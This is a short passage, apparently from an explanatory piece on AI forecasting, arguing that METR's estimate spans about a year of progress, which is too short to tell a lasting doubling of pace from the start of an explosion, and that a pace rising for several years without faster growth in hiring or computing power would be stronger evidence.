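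METR's estimate covers about a year of progress, which is too short to distinguish a lasting doubling of the pace from the start of an explosion. Better evidence of an explosion would be a pace that keeps rising for several years while hiring and computing power grow no faster than before.
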